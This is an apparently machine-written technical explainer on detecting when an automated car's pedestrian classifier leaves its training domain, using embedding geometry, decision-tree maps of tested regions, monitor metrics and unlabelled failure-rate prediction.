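# Using the geometry of a vision network's embeddings to detect when a vehicle has left the model's training domain

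## What an embedding is and what leaving the training domain means

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and returns a prediction about it, such as what kind of object it shows. Just before the last step, the network represents the image as a list of numbers called an embedding. Images that the network processes alike have similar embeddings, so an embedding's position gives information about how the network will handle the image. Engineers who build such networks into cars and aircraft can use this geometry to check whether a new image resembles the ones they used to train and test the network.

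Suppose a classifier decides whether a crop from a car's camera shows a pedestrian. Its developers trained it only on daytime images, and it did well on daytime test images. At night, the classifier receives a dark crop with a pale shape at the edge of the headlights and returns "no pedestrian" with 98% confidence. It could return the same output for a crop taken on a clear afternoon, so the output alone doesn't show that the car has left the training domain.

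### From an image to a confident answer

O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) built pedestrian classifiers of this kind in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, and this section uses their notation. The input x is a colour crop of 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. The networks are feed-forward, meaning that computation runs through the layers in one direction. All the layers except the last form a feature extractor, φ, which turns x into the embedding φ(x), a vector of 4,096 numbers in their VGG and AlexNet networks and 1,664 in their DenseNet.

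The last layer is linear. For each class it multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant:

f(x) = Wφ(x) + b

The results are one score per class, called logits. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total to turn them into shares of 100%. If the score for "no pedestrian" is 4 higher than the score for "pedestrian", softmax gives 98% to "no pedestrian". The shares of the classes on the developers' list always add up to 100%, so none is left for "unlike anything in the training data".

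With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference between two weighted sums, and therefore on a single direction in the embedding space. An embedding can move any distance along the other 4,095 directions and the output stays at 98%. The basic reason for looking at the embedding is that a night crop may be visibly out of place there while the output looks normal.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger result for networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. An input that moves ever further from the data eventually stays on one piece, where the gap between the scores almost always keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100%. But pixel values are bounded, so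 real images cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. Because of this limit, and because a night image's pixel values are close to the minimum, the theorem doesn't predict the 98% for this particular crop. It does show that confidence can't be relied on to fall as inputs get stranger.

### Why images fill so little of the space

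Splitting each axis of a 4,096-dimensional embedding space in half divides the space into 2^4096 cells. Any test set will have images in only a tiny fraction of them. Mapping such a space is conceivable only because the embeddings of real images occupy a small part of it.

Random pixel values practically never form a picture, but slightly changing the brightness or contrast of a real picture usually gives another realistic one. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent ways in which its data vary. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it at between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although each image has 150,528 pixel values. For small images of handwritten digits, the estimates are 7 to 13.

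The estimates come from counting neighbours. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a sheet, the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. We can therefore estimate d from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours, provided the density of points is roughly constant nearby. Nobody knows whether photographs meet that condition, so Pope and colleagues tested the method on artificial images from a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. The spread from 26 to 43 comes from varying the number of neighbours used.

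Embeddings are thin in the same sense. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, put the intrinsic dimension of a 512-number embedding at about 19. Compressing the embeddings to 19 numbers did lose some information, as accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet fell from 83.4% to 77.0%. *Twins* (2026) estimates about 15 dimensions for the 768-number embeddings of SigLIP, a vision foundation model (a large image model trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks). That estimate uses only the ratio between the distances to a point's first and second neighbours. In preliminary tests, Pope and colleagues got unreasonable values from this method on some images, so "about 15" is best read as tens at most, and certainly not hundreds.

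Mathematicians call a low-dimensional curved surface inside a larger space a manifold, so the part of the embedding space that real images occupy is called the embedding manifold. Treating it as a single manifold is a simplification. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image datasets lie on several disconnected pieces and that their intrinsic dimension varies from place to place. If embeddings have the same structure, one boundary around all of them would enclose a lot of empty space, so a map needs many smaller regions, which a decision tree can provide.

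### Four sets that are easy to confuse

"The car has left the conditions the model knows" can mean that it has left any of four things.

- The training domain is the range of conditions represented in the training data. For the classifier above this means daylight, and whatever weather, streets and cameras the developers happened to include.
- The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions for which engineers designed the driving system. The usual definition comes from the standards body SAE, and Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, quote it: it covers environment, geography, time of day, and features of the road and traffic.
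- The training distribution adds frequencies. It is the probability distribution from which the training images came, so it includes how common dusk, rain or a crowded crossing is.
- The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given model is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer. Retrain the network and the model scope changes, even if the data and the design stay as they were.

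None of the four has a boundary you can look up. The ODD describes the world in words, and no list can cover every driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out. The network receives pixels, however, and Abrecht and colleagues consider a detailed pixel-level specification impossible. As a result, the training domain is vague too.

The training distribution has a fuzzy edge of its own. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, step by step, and a network's accuracy went from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. At which step did the images stop belonging? The model scope has an exact definition, but finding its edge would take the right answer for every possible input. (The term also has a second use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing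 System* (2026), an input is "out of model scope" if it fails to activate the internal features on which the prediction relies, whether or not the output is wrong.)

Each pair of sets can come apart on the road:

- Training domain and ODD: the manufacturer designed the car for day and night driving, but the classifier has had only daytime images. Night is inside the ODD and outside the training domain.
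- Training domain and training distribution: suppose that 2% of the training crops come from dusk. A commuter who drives only at dusk stays inside the training domain, yet the stream of crops from that car looks nothing like a sample from the training distribution.
- Training domain and model scope: a rare traffic sign appears in a handful of training images, and the network fails to learn it anyway. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use this example.
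- ODD and training distribution: if the ODD ends at the Munich city limits, a street in another German city lies outside it. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, think a standard detector of unfamiliar images is unlikely to tell the difference.
- ODD and model scope: an owner imports a car designed for US roads into the UK, another case from Hodge and colleagues. The car has left its ODD, and its classifier may still be right about most British pedestrians.
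- Training distribution and model scope: on an ordinary sunny street, of just the kind in the training data, the classifier misses a person half hidden by a van. Errors occur even on the training images themselves. One network that Guérin and colleagues used got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong.

Nothing guarantees that in-distribution images lie inside the ODD unless somebody checks. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, place them there because developers should collect data to fit the ODD. But when they checked a dataset of runway images for aircraft landing, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay within the ODD they had specified, and they had to throw out the rest. Cheng and colleagues instead require that whatever a detector accepts as familiar lie inside the operational domain,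 which seems better than assuming that it does.

### Two ways for the world to change

A covariate shift, such as one caused by fog or a new camera, changes the look of the inputs while the classes stay the same. Hodge and colleagues describe it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), when the probability of each label for a given input, p(y|x), does not change. One of their examples is a model trained by day and deployed at night. In a semantic shift, the inputs include kinds of object that were absent from the training data. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters. Many detection datasets contain no scooter riders, and a detector would generally label one as a pedestrian.

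The kind of shift affects what a monitor should do. A pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian, and a network trained without night images may still classify the crop correctly, so rejecting it could discard a correct answer. After a semantic shift, the network may have no correct label to give. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier for cars and trucks that receives a picture of a dog. Both available labels are wrong, but the network may still pick "truck" with high confidence.

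A pedestrian classifier is a partial exception, because its "no pedestrian" class covers everything else, including a kangaroo, even if no training image contained one. A wrong label is also not always dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues observe that if a network mistakes an unknown stop sign for a different sign that also orders the car to stop, the car stops.

### Three questions for a monitor

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a model's inputs, internal activations or outputs while the model operates. It might be used to answer three questions about the night drive.

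Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from outside the distribution of the training data. The night crop is OOD, regardless of the classifier's output.

Error prediction means judging whether a particular output is wrong. Here that depends on whether the pale shape is a person, which the monitor has to judge without the label. Guérin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a safety monitor is to predict errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. Experiments have to determine how good a proxy it is.

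O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, used the term network generalization prediction for estimating a model's performance in a new domain without labelled data from it. For a pedestrian detector, their predictions came within 5% of the observed performance. They described each domain by interpretable features of the scene, whereas O'Brien and colleagues in 2022 needed only the embeddings of unlabelled images. Network generalization prediction estimates a failure rate for a whole set of images. A prediction that the model will fail on 40% of night crops may be enough to justify keeping the car off the road after dark, but it doesn't show whether the model will fail on a particular crop that contains a person.

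Researchers disagree about which of the three questions a check on embeddings answers. Li and colleagues argue that it answers none of them exactly. A distance in the embedding space measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training images, but the network learned only features that helped to separate its own classes. If nothing in φ distinguishes dogs from trucks, a dog's embedding will fall among those of trucks, and no distance will reveal that the dog is new. Scores based on the logits have a different flaw, because they measure uncertainty about which label to choose, and a familiar image can be ambiguous.

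Dario and colleagues count every check on internal features as a search for errors, because an odd embedding may come from an odd image or from the network mishandling a normal one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. They reserve "OOD monitor" for checks on the input and data about it. Guérin and colleagues had treated error detection and OOD detection as ways to evaluate a monitor rather than as kinds of monitor. Guérin's version is easier to work with because the same embedding check can be scored both ways.

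### Scoring a monitor

Suppose that a monitor gives every crop a familiarity score and rejects those below a threshold, and that its developers set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of daytime crops. These are invented counts for 1,250 crops:

| | Accepted, model right | Accepted, model wrong | Rejected, model right | Rejected, model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime crops | 900 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1,000 |
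| Night crops | 70 | 30 | 80 | 70 | 250 |
| All | 970 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 1,250 |

Precision is the share of the monitor's rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of crops it should reject that it did reject. Both depend on what the monitor is supposed to find. If the target is night crops, 150 of the 200 rejections are justified (precision 75%), and the monitor has caught 150 of 250 night crops (recall 60%). If the target is errors, 80 of the 200 rejections are justified (precision 40%), and the monitor has caught 80 of the model's 160 errors (recall 50%). Most of the errors it misses are in daylight.

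FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts as familiar when the threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so a lower value is better. Here the monitor accepts 100 of 250 night crops, which gives an FPR95 of 40%.

We can't calculate AUROC from the table because it requires the individual scores. Pairing every night crop with every daytime crop makes 250,000 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction of them in which the night crop has the less familiar score. If there are 225,000 such pairs, AUROC is 0.90. Random scores would give 0.5. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard distance on its embeddings to detect dogs, and the AUROC was close to chance at 0.537.

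Precision depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but AUROC and FPR95 do not. If the same monitor, with the same threshold, receives 10,000 daytime crops and only 25 night crops, it rejects about 500 of the daytime crops and 15 of the night crops. Its precision at finding night crops falls from 75% to 3%, while its AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

Papers use the word "positive" in incompatible ways. In the precision and recall above, a positive is a crop that the monitor rejects. The name FPR95 follows the opposite convention, in which familiar inputs are the positives and an accepted night crop is a false positive. Reversing both the convention and the scores doesn't change AUROC, but FPR95 then measures the share of daytime crops rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the night crops. Dario and colleagues define a true positive as a wrong prediction that the monitor rejects, and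 *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise gives misclassified inputs the value 1. O'Brien and colleagues (2022) use "positive" for the pedestrian class, independently of any monitor. So when the classifier misses a pedestrian and a monitor rejects the crop, O'Brien and colleagues count a false negative, while Dario and colleagues count a true positive.

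## Mapping the tested regions of an embedding space with a decision tree

To check a live image against earlier test results, engineers need to divide the embedding space into regions and record the network's successes and failures in each. A grid is enough for features that people can name. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) sorted pedestrians into 60 cells by ten levels of image brightness, three types of scene, and whether the person was in the road. A grid over a whole embedding would be almost entirely empty, so they used a decision tree, which splits the space only where a split helps to separate one kind of result from another.

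A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, each about a single number, such as "is coordinate 7 at most 2.0?" Each answer leads to another question or to an endpoint called a leaf. Embeddings with the same answers reach the same leaf, so each leaf corresponds to one region of the space.

### Building the map

O'Brien and colleagues start from a trained network with feature extractor φ and proceed as follows.

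1. Take labelled images from the internal test set, which has the same distribution as the training data, and compute the embedding φ(x) of each.
2. Compare the network's output for each image with the label and record the outcome. For a pedestrian classifier, a true positive is a pedestrian it found, a false negative is a pedestrian it missed, a false positive is a false alarm, and a true negative is a crop it rightly labelled "no pedestrian".
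3. Fit a decision tree, at most ten questions deep, that predicts the outcome from the embedding.
4. For each leaf l, count the test images that reach it, N_l, and calculate how often each outcome a occurred: p(a|l) = (number of these images with outcome a) / N_l.
5. List the coordinates that appear in the questions on the path to leaf l, and call this list d_l. For each coordinate d on the list, record the lowest and highest values among the leaf's test embeddings. The leaf's tested region is H_l = {z : min_l[d] ≤ z[d] ≤ max_l[d] for every d in d_l}.
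6. For a new image, compute the embedding, follow the questions to a leaf and check the ranges. If the embedding is inside all of them, report the leaf's outcome frequencies. Otherwise, send the image to an extra leaf, number L + 1, where the outcome is unknown.

In step 3, the fitting software builds the tree from the top down. It tries the available coordinates and thresholds and keeps the cut that gives the most information about the outcome, then repeats the search on each side of the cut. The standard way to measure this information starts from entropy:

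entropy = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of images with outcome a. Entropy is 0 if every image has the same outcome and 2 bits if four outcomes are equally common. The information gain of a cut is the entropy before the cut minus the size-weighted average entropy of the two parts.

The depth limit is meant to keep the tree from overfitting by drawing regions around chance patterns in the test set. O'Brien chose a limit of ten arbitrarily, got good results and did not experiment much with other depths. A tree of depth ten can have up to 1,024 leaves, but hers stopped growing before reaching that number. She fitted nine trees, one for each of three network architectures on each of three tasks: telling pedestrians from background, melanomas from benign skin lesions, and animals from objects.

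Users can choose the outcomes to suit the task. Success and failure would be enough for a simple error rate, but O'Brien kept missed melanomas separate from false alarms because missing one is dangerous for the patient. In the map, she marked the outcome of untested cases as unknown and let users decide what to assume, whereas in her grid she assumed that the network would miss every pedestrian in a cell without test data.

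In this method, calling a region "tested" means only that some of the developers' labelled images fall within it. O'Brien's pedestrian maps used crops from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of US driving images taken by day and night and in varied weather. The positive examples were square crops around pedestrians, and the negative examples were random patches of the scene. Random patches will seldom contain a shop-window mannequin or a poster of a person, so a map built this way may contain little information about the false alarms such objects cause.

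### Why the map uses labelled test images

To learn where the network fails, the tree needs examples of failures. Networks often make very few errors on their training images, so a map built from those images would assign almost every region a failure rate near zero. Those rates would be too low for new images, even ones from the same streets. Test images give a fairer sample of errors, provided that the developers did not use them to train or tune the network.

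Singla, Nushi and colleagues had earlier made the opposite choice in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020). They fitted small decision trees to the training images to find groups on which an ImageNet classifier often failed. They used the training images because there were about 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. This worked because their classifier still got many training images wrong, including 31% of those labelled "purse". They also wanted to give engineers a few readable descriptions of failures to investigate, which is a different purpose, and they say explicitly that the descriptions are not meant to predict failure.

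Developers can't train on the labelled images they reserve for testing. For a melanoma classifier in her dissertation, O'Brien reserved 4,544 images for testing and trained on 3,137. If a tree divided those test images among all 1,024 possible leaves, each leaf would receive an average of about 4.4.

### How ten coordinates can be enough

A path with ten questions uses at most ten of the 4,096 coordinates in a VGG or AlexNet embedding, and fewer if it tests the same coordinate more than once. The other coordinates, at least 4,086 of them, have no effect on where the map places an image that follows that path. Paths to different leaves can use different coordinates, so the whole map may use many more than ten.

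This is less wasteful than it sounds, because embeddings of real images vary in only tens of independent ways. Their thousands of coordinates must therefore carry overlapping information, and one can often stand in for many others. The tree also needs only enough information to predict which of four outcomes is likely, not to describe the image.

Singla and colleagues took features from a network separate from the classifier, trained to resist small changes to the pixels, and found one coordinate that responded to the buckles on purses. When its value was below 0.3641, the classifier's error rate on purses rose from 31% to 42%, and 64% of all its errors on purses occurred below that value. A single coordinate can therefore help identify likely failures, although the classifier was still right about most of the purses below the threshold.

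There is also a statistical reason to keep the number small. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) uses a result that the distance between a sample of n embeddings and the full distribution shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. Halving the distance therefore takes about 2^d times as many images, which is four times as many in two dimensions, 1,024 times in ten, and more than 500,000 times in 19. A few thousand labelled images can cover a handful of coordinates reasonably well, but not the whole embedding manifold.

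None of this guarantees that ten coordinates are enough for a particular network. The evidence is that O'Brien's maps gave good estimates of failure rates in most of her experiments.

### A map with two leaves

The smallest possible map has one question and two leaves. Suppose that the tree for a pedestrian classifier asks only whether coordinate 7 is at most 2.0. Of 500 test crops, 400 answer to "yes" and reach leaf A, while 100 reach leaf B. These counts are invented:

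| | True negatives | True positives | False negatives | False positives | Total | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf A | 384 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 400 | 12 (3%) |
| Leaf B | 15 | 45 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 40 (40%) |

The cut reduces the entropy of the outcomes from 1.01 bits to a weighted average of 0.60 bits, an information gain of about 0.4 bits.

In leaf A, coordinate 7 ranges from 0.1 to 1.8 among the test crops, and in leaf B it ranges from 2.1 to 5.0. Three new images arrive:

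- The first has a value of 1.2. It belongs in leaf A, inside the tested range, and the map reports a 3% error rate.
- The second has a value of 3.4. It belongs in leaf B, and the map reports a 40% error rate.
- The third has a value of 6.3. The tree sends it towards leaf B, but 6.3 is above the highest tested value of 5.0, so the map reports "unknown".

The third image shows why step 5 is necessary. An ordinary decision tree assigns every image to a leaf. It would send an image with a value of 6.3, or even 6,300, to leaf B and report 40%, although no test crop had a value near these. The ranges also leave a gap between the leaves, so an image with a value of 1.9 would be unknown too, even though there are test crops on both sides.

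The 3% error rate for leaf A would be a poor guide for a crop that contains a pedestrian. The leaf contains only 13 pedestrians, and the network missed nine of them. The rate is low because of the 387 crops without a pedestrian. This is a good reason to keep the four outcomes separate.

Leaf B has a similar problem. The network answered "no pedestrian" for 45 of the leaf's crops and was wrong on 30 of them (67%). It answered "pedestrian" for the other 55 and was wrong on ten (18%). The vehicle already has the network's answer when it consults the map, but p(a|l) doesn't depend on that answer and is 40% in both cases. O'Brien flags an image as a likely error only if more than half of the test images in its leaf were errors, so the "no pedestrian" answers in leaf B aren't flagged, even though most of them were wrong.

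### A box instead of a convex hull

The formula in step 5 gives the smallest box that contains the points and has sides parallel to the axes. O'Brien and colleagues call this tested region, H_l, a convex hull, but the two shapes are usually different. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) defines the convex hull of a set of points as the smallest convex set that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around nails in a board. The box always contains the hull, and usually a lot of empty space as well.

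A few hundred dots might lie along the diagonal of a square ten units wide, from bottom left to top right, with none more than one unit above or below the diagonal. A rubber band around the dots would enclose at most 19 of the 100 square units. The box is the entire square, so the bottom right corner counts as tested even though it is more than six units from the nearest dot.

Images from the road could fall in such a corner. Suppose that the horizontal coordinate increases with brightness and the vertical one with contrast, and that the test images were either bright with strong contrast or dark with weak contrast. A crop showing bright fog, with weak contrast, would fall in the bottom right corner. Each of its two values occurs in the test images, but the combination doesn't, so checking the coordinates one at a time wouldn't reveal that the crop is new.

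The problem grows with the number of coordinates. If the test embeddings fill a disc that touches every side of its box, they occupy 79% of the box. In ten dimensions, a ball that touches every side occupies only 0.25% of its box.

More cuts can exclude some of the empty space. If the tree divides the square down the middle, each half gets its own box, five units wide and six high, and the bottom right corner is outside both. However, the tree makes cuts where outcomes differ, regardless of where the empty space is. If the network performs equally well along the whole diagonal, no cut has any information gain and the large box remains.

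A true convex hull would exclude the foggy crop, but in the full embedding space it would also exclude nearly every other new image, so a monitor based on it would reject ordinary images. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the existing data. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 test images fall outside the hull of the training images, although networks classify most of them correctly. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds the same problem with only 64 features.

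A hull is more practical within the few coordinates of one leaf, at least if the leaf contains plenty of images. But if the points formed a crescent, the hull would also enclose the empty space inside the curve. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that a hull is always appropriate, and suggest measuring the distance to the test samples instead of making an all-or-nothing decision. The box is simpler, since checking it takes at most 20 comparisons.

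### What the map can miss

The empty corners of a box at least lie between tested values. But H_l has no limits in the coordinates that its leaf doesn't use, so an image can have an extreme value in any of them and still count as tested.

The tree makes this worse by selecting only coordinates that help explain errors on the test images. Suppose a coordinate is zero for every test image because it responds to a pattern that none of them contain. A cut on a constant coordinate has no information gain, so the tree never uses it. If the pattern later appears on the road, the coordinate may jump. That jump could help reveal that the image is new, but it won't affect which region the tree assigns the image to.

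O'Brien and colleagues give a related warning about adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes made deliberately to cause an error. Their networks were trained on ImageNet before being adapted to the new tasks, so an altered ImageNet photograph may keep enough of its original characteristics to land inside a tested region. An attacker who knew the map would have an even easier task, needing only to keep ten coordinates within their ranges.

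A region can also be well tested for one class and untested for another. In the skin images O'Brien used, the training melanomas all had colour saturation below about 38%, while the benign lesions went up to 70%. The data therefore gave no clear indication of how often the classifier would recognise a melanoma in a strongly saturated image. A leaf of such images could contain hundreds of true negatives and nothing else. If a saturated melanoma landed there, the map would classify it as familiar and assign it a failure rate near zero.

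#### Leaves with few images

The reported failure rates are unreliable in leaves with few test images. If three images reach a leaf and the network gets all three right, the map shows a failure rate of 0%, but a network that fails half the time would also get all three right one time in eight. The only limit O'Brien describes on the tree's growth is its depth, and tree software normally stops cutting when all the images in a leaf have the same outcome. Some leaves may therefore have few images and a misleading failure rate of 0%.

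The frequencies also come from the same images that determined the cuts. The software searches thousands of coordinates for the cuts that best separate errors from successes, and some of the separation it finds will be due to chance. The good and bad leaves would usually differ less on new images.

Uncertainty wrappers, a related family of methods, deal with both problems. A wrapper uses a decision tree to estimate the likelihood that a model's output is wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a version in which developers estimate each leaf's error rate on data not used to build the tree. They then report an upper limit at a chosen confidence level instead of the observed frequency, and a separate model checks whether the input is within the intended scope. If the counts came from fresh images, the upper limit at 95% confidence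 would be just under 5% for leaf A, about 49% for leaf B, and 63% for the leaf with three successes.

A traffic-sign experiment in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) was stricter, requiring at least 200 calibration samples in every leaf and a confidence level of 99.9%. With these settings, even a leaf with 200 samples and no errors gets an upper limit of about 3.4% on its error rate. The 200-sample minimum would also make the map less detailed, because leaf B has only 100 images. Pruning would merge it with leaf A, and every familiar image would get the same 10.4% error rate.

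The ranges are also less reliable in leaves with few test images. If a leaf has n test images and a new image comes from the same distribution, the new image has a chance of about 2/(n + 1) of falling outside the range for a given coordinate. With ten coordinates, the chance that it falls outside at least one range can be up to ten times as large, which is about 5% with 400 test images and 20% with 100. With fewer than 20 images, the calculation gives no useful limit. Some "unknown" results may therefore come from a shortage of test images rather than anything strange about the input. To measure how often this happens, developers would have to run a second set of ordinary images through the finished map, because the boxes are built to contain every image in the test set.

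#### One cut at a time

The software chooses each cut without considering later cuts. Suppose that the network fails when coordinates 12 and 40 are both high or both low, and succeeds otherwise. Together they predict every failure, but if the four combinations are equally common, neither coordinate alone gives any information. The software will pass over both and choose another coordinate that happens to line up with the errors, and with 4,096 candidates and a few hundred images, there will be one. Singla and colleagues had the same concern and reduced their features to the 20 most informative before fitting a tree of depth three at most. That makes cuts based on chance matches less likely, but if the software ranks features one by one, it would discard coordinates 12 and 40 before fitting the tree.

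The cuts also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. If we rotate the embedding space by a matrix R and replace the last layer's weights W with WRᵀ, every output stays the same, since WRᵀRφ(x) = Wφ(x). But each coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones, so the tree will divide the space into different boxes. Two networks that give the same output for every image can therefore have different tested regions. O'Brien suggests trying random forests, which combine many trees. This would make the result less dependent on any one cut, but each tree would still use the same axes.

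Finally, the estimates change abruptly at the cuts. If the ranges in the two-leaf map met at 2.0, an image with a value of 1.99 would get a 3% error rate and one with 2.01 would get 40%, even though the two might be consecutive frames from the same camera. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries* aims to reduce these jumps.

### Later work

O'Brien and colleagues published a revised version of their paper in 2023 that compared the map with other recent methods and found that the map predicted failure rates best on average. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a test or extension of the map, though two later studies are relevant to its components.

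*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) supports the assumption that errors gather in particular regions, though in a different embedding space, whose vectors are computed from gradients and reflect how the training images influenced each prediction. A search of 5,000 ImageNet test images found 25 groups, each with at least 25 images and accuracy no higher than 40%. The classifier's accuracy was 69% overall but 34.9% in these groups, which contained 954 images (19%) and about 40% of all the errors. Because the search selected the groups for their errors, accuracy on new images in the same regions would probably be somewhat higher.

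The other study, *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023), tested small neural networks as alternatives to a decision tree for detecting errors in Yolo, an object detector, on the Kitti driving images. Adding three hidden layers to the simplest alternative raised precision from 86.0% to 91.7%, while recall stayed near 95%. The study still favoured decision trees because the neural detectors took longer to train and were harder to tune, and the extra layers made their decisions harder to explain.

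## Predicting the failure rate in a new domain without labels

A carmaker that has tested its pedestrian classifier in the United States may want to know how often it would fail in Germany. The carmaker can collect German images cheaply, but labelling them is expensive. It can instead use an embedding map to predict the failure rate from unlabelled images, by counting how many fall in each region of the map and looking up the failure rate recorded there.

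### From regions to a failure rate

Suppose that M new images arrive and M_l of them reach leaf l. The share of images in that leaf is p(l) = M_l / M. Images outside every tested range go to the extra leaf, L + 1. Each image is in exactly one leaf, so the true rate of an outcome a in the new domain is

p_new(a) = Σ p_new(a|l) p(l), summed over all L + 1 leaves.

Nobody knows p_new(a|l) without labels. O'Brien and colleagues therefore substitute the frequencies from the test set:

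p(a) = Σ p(a|l) p(l), summed over the L tested leaves.

They report the share of images in the extra leaf separately, as "unknown".

In the two-leaf map from the previous section, the error rate was 3% in leaf A and 40% in leaf B. Of 1,000 new crops, suppose that 600 fall in A, 250 in B and 150 outside both tested ranges. The predicted failure rate is

0.60 × 3% + 0.25 × 40% = 11.8%.

This counts all 150 unknown crops as correct. If they all fail, the failure rate is 26.8%, and if they fail as often as the other 850, it is 13.9%. The failure rate on the original test set was 10.4%.

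The same sum gives the predicted share of each outcome. Missed pedestrians make up 8.85% of the new crops and correctly identified pedestrians 11.85%, so the classifier would miss about 43% of the pedestrians in the tested regions.

This calculation is a form of importance weighting, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble the current data. Leaf A had 80% of the test crops but has only 60% of the new ones, so each of its test crops gets a weight of 0.75. Each test crop in leaf B gets a weight of 1.25. The weighted total of the 52 test errors is 12 × 0.75 + 40 × 1.25 = 59, which is again 11.8% of the 500 crops. Importance weighting normally requires the density of the data at every point, which is impractical to estimate in thousands of dimensions, but here it only requires counting the images in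 each leaf.

The formula assumes that the error rate within each leaf stays the same in the new domain. This is a stronger assumption than covariate shift, because a leaf contains many different images, and their mix can change even if the label probabilities for each image don't. In leaf A, the classifier missed nine of the 13 pedestrians. If 10% of the German crops in that leaf contained pedestrians, and the classifier missed the same share of them, the leaf's error rate would be 7.6% instead of 3%. The overall prediction should then have been 14.6%.

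Smaller regions make the assumption more plausible because the images in each are more alike, but each region has fewer images, so its failure rate is less certain. Even for leaf B, which has 100 images, varying the failure rate across its 95% confidence interval moves the prediction by about 2.5 percentage points either way.

### An earlier version with named conditions

O'Brien and colleagues first used a sum of this kind in 2021, with regions defined by conditions that people can name. They described each pedestrian by a few labelled features, such as image brightness, and called the space of these features a Context Subspace. For each combination of features c, they measured the average loss g(c) on test data, counting a missed pedestrian as 1 and a detected one as 0. The predicted loss in a new domain is Σ p(c) g(c), where p(c) is the probability of c in that domain. These probabilities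 can come from general knowledge, such as how often it snows in Boston, so engineers could predict the loss before collecting any images from the new domain.

There were nine candidate features, including weather, time of day, type of street and the number of people in view. O'Brien and colleagues chose among them greedily, adding one feature at a time. The score of a candidate was

ΔI = I(L, C_j) − Σ I(C_k, C_j),

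where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is the information that the candidate C_j gives about the loss L. The sum subtracts what it shares with each feature C_k already chosen. Brightness came first, followed by whether the pedestrian was in the road and the type of street. Time of day came only fifth, presumably because it overlaps so much with brightness.

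More features give a finer description but leave more combinations untested. To decide how many to keep, they split the test set in half at random 50 times and each time used one half to predict the loss in the other. Three features gave the smallest average error, 0.63%. These features produced the grid of 60 cells described in the previous section, where everyone in an untested cell counts as missed.

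They tested the grid on Faster R-CNN, an object detector, using 10,000 images from Berkeley Deep Drive to measure g(c). They made four new domains from the other 70,000 images, combining day or night with small or large groups of people. The detector's recall, the share of pedestrians it found, ranged from 47% to 87% across these domains. The predictions were within 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for pedestrians outside the road and within 2 to 5 points for pedestrians in the road. Every prediction for people in the road was too low, because the test set contained only 484 of them, compared with 11,169 elsewhere, which left more cells empty. One prediction, for large groups in the road at night, had a significant error, but that category contained only one image.

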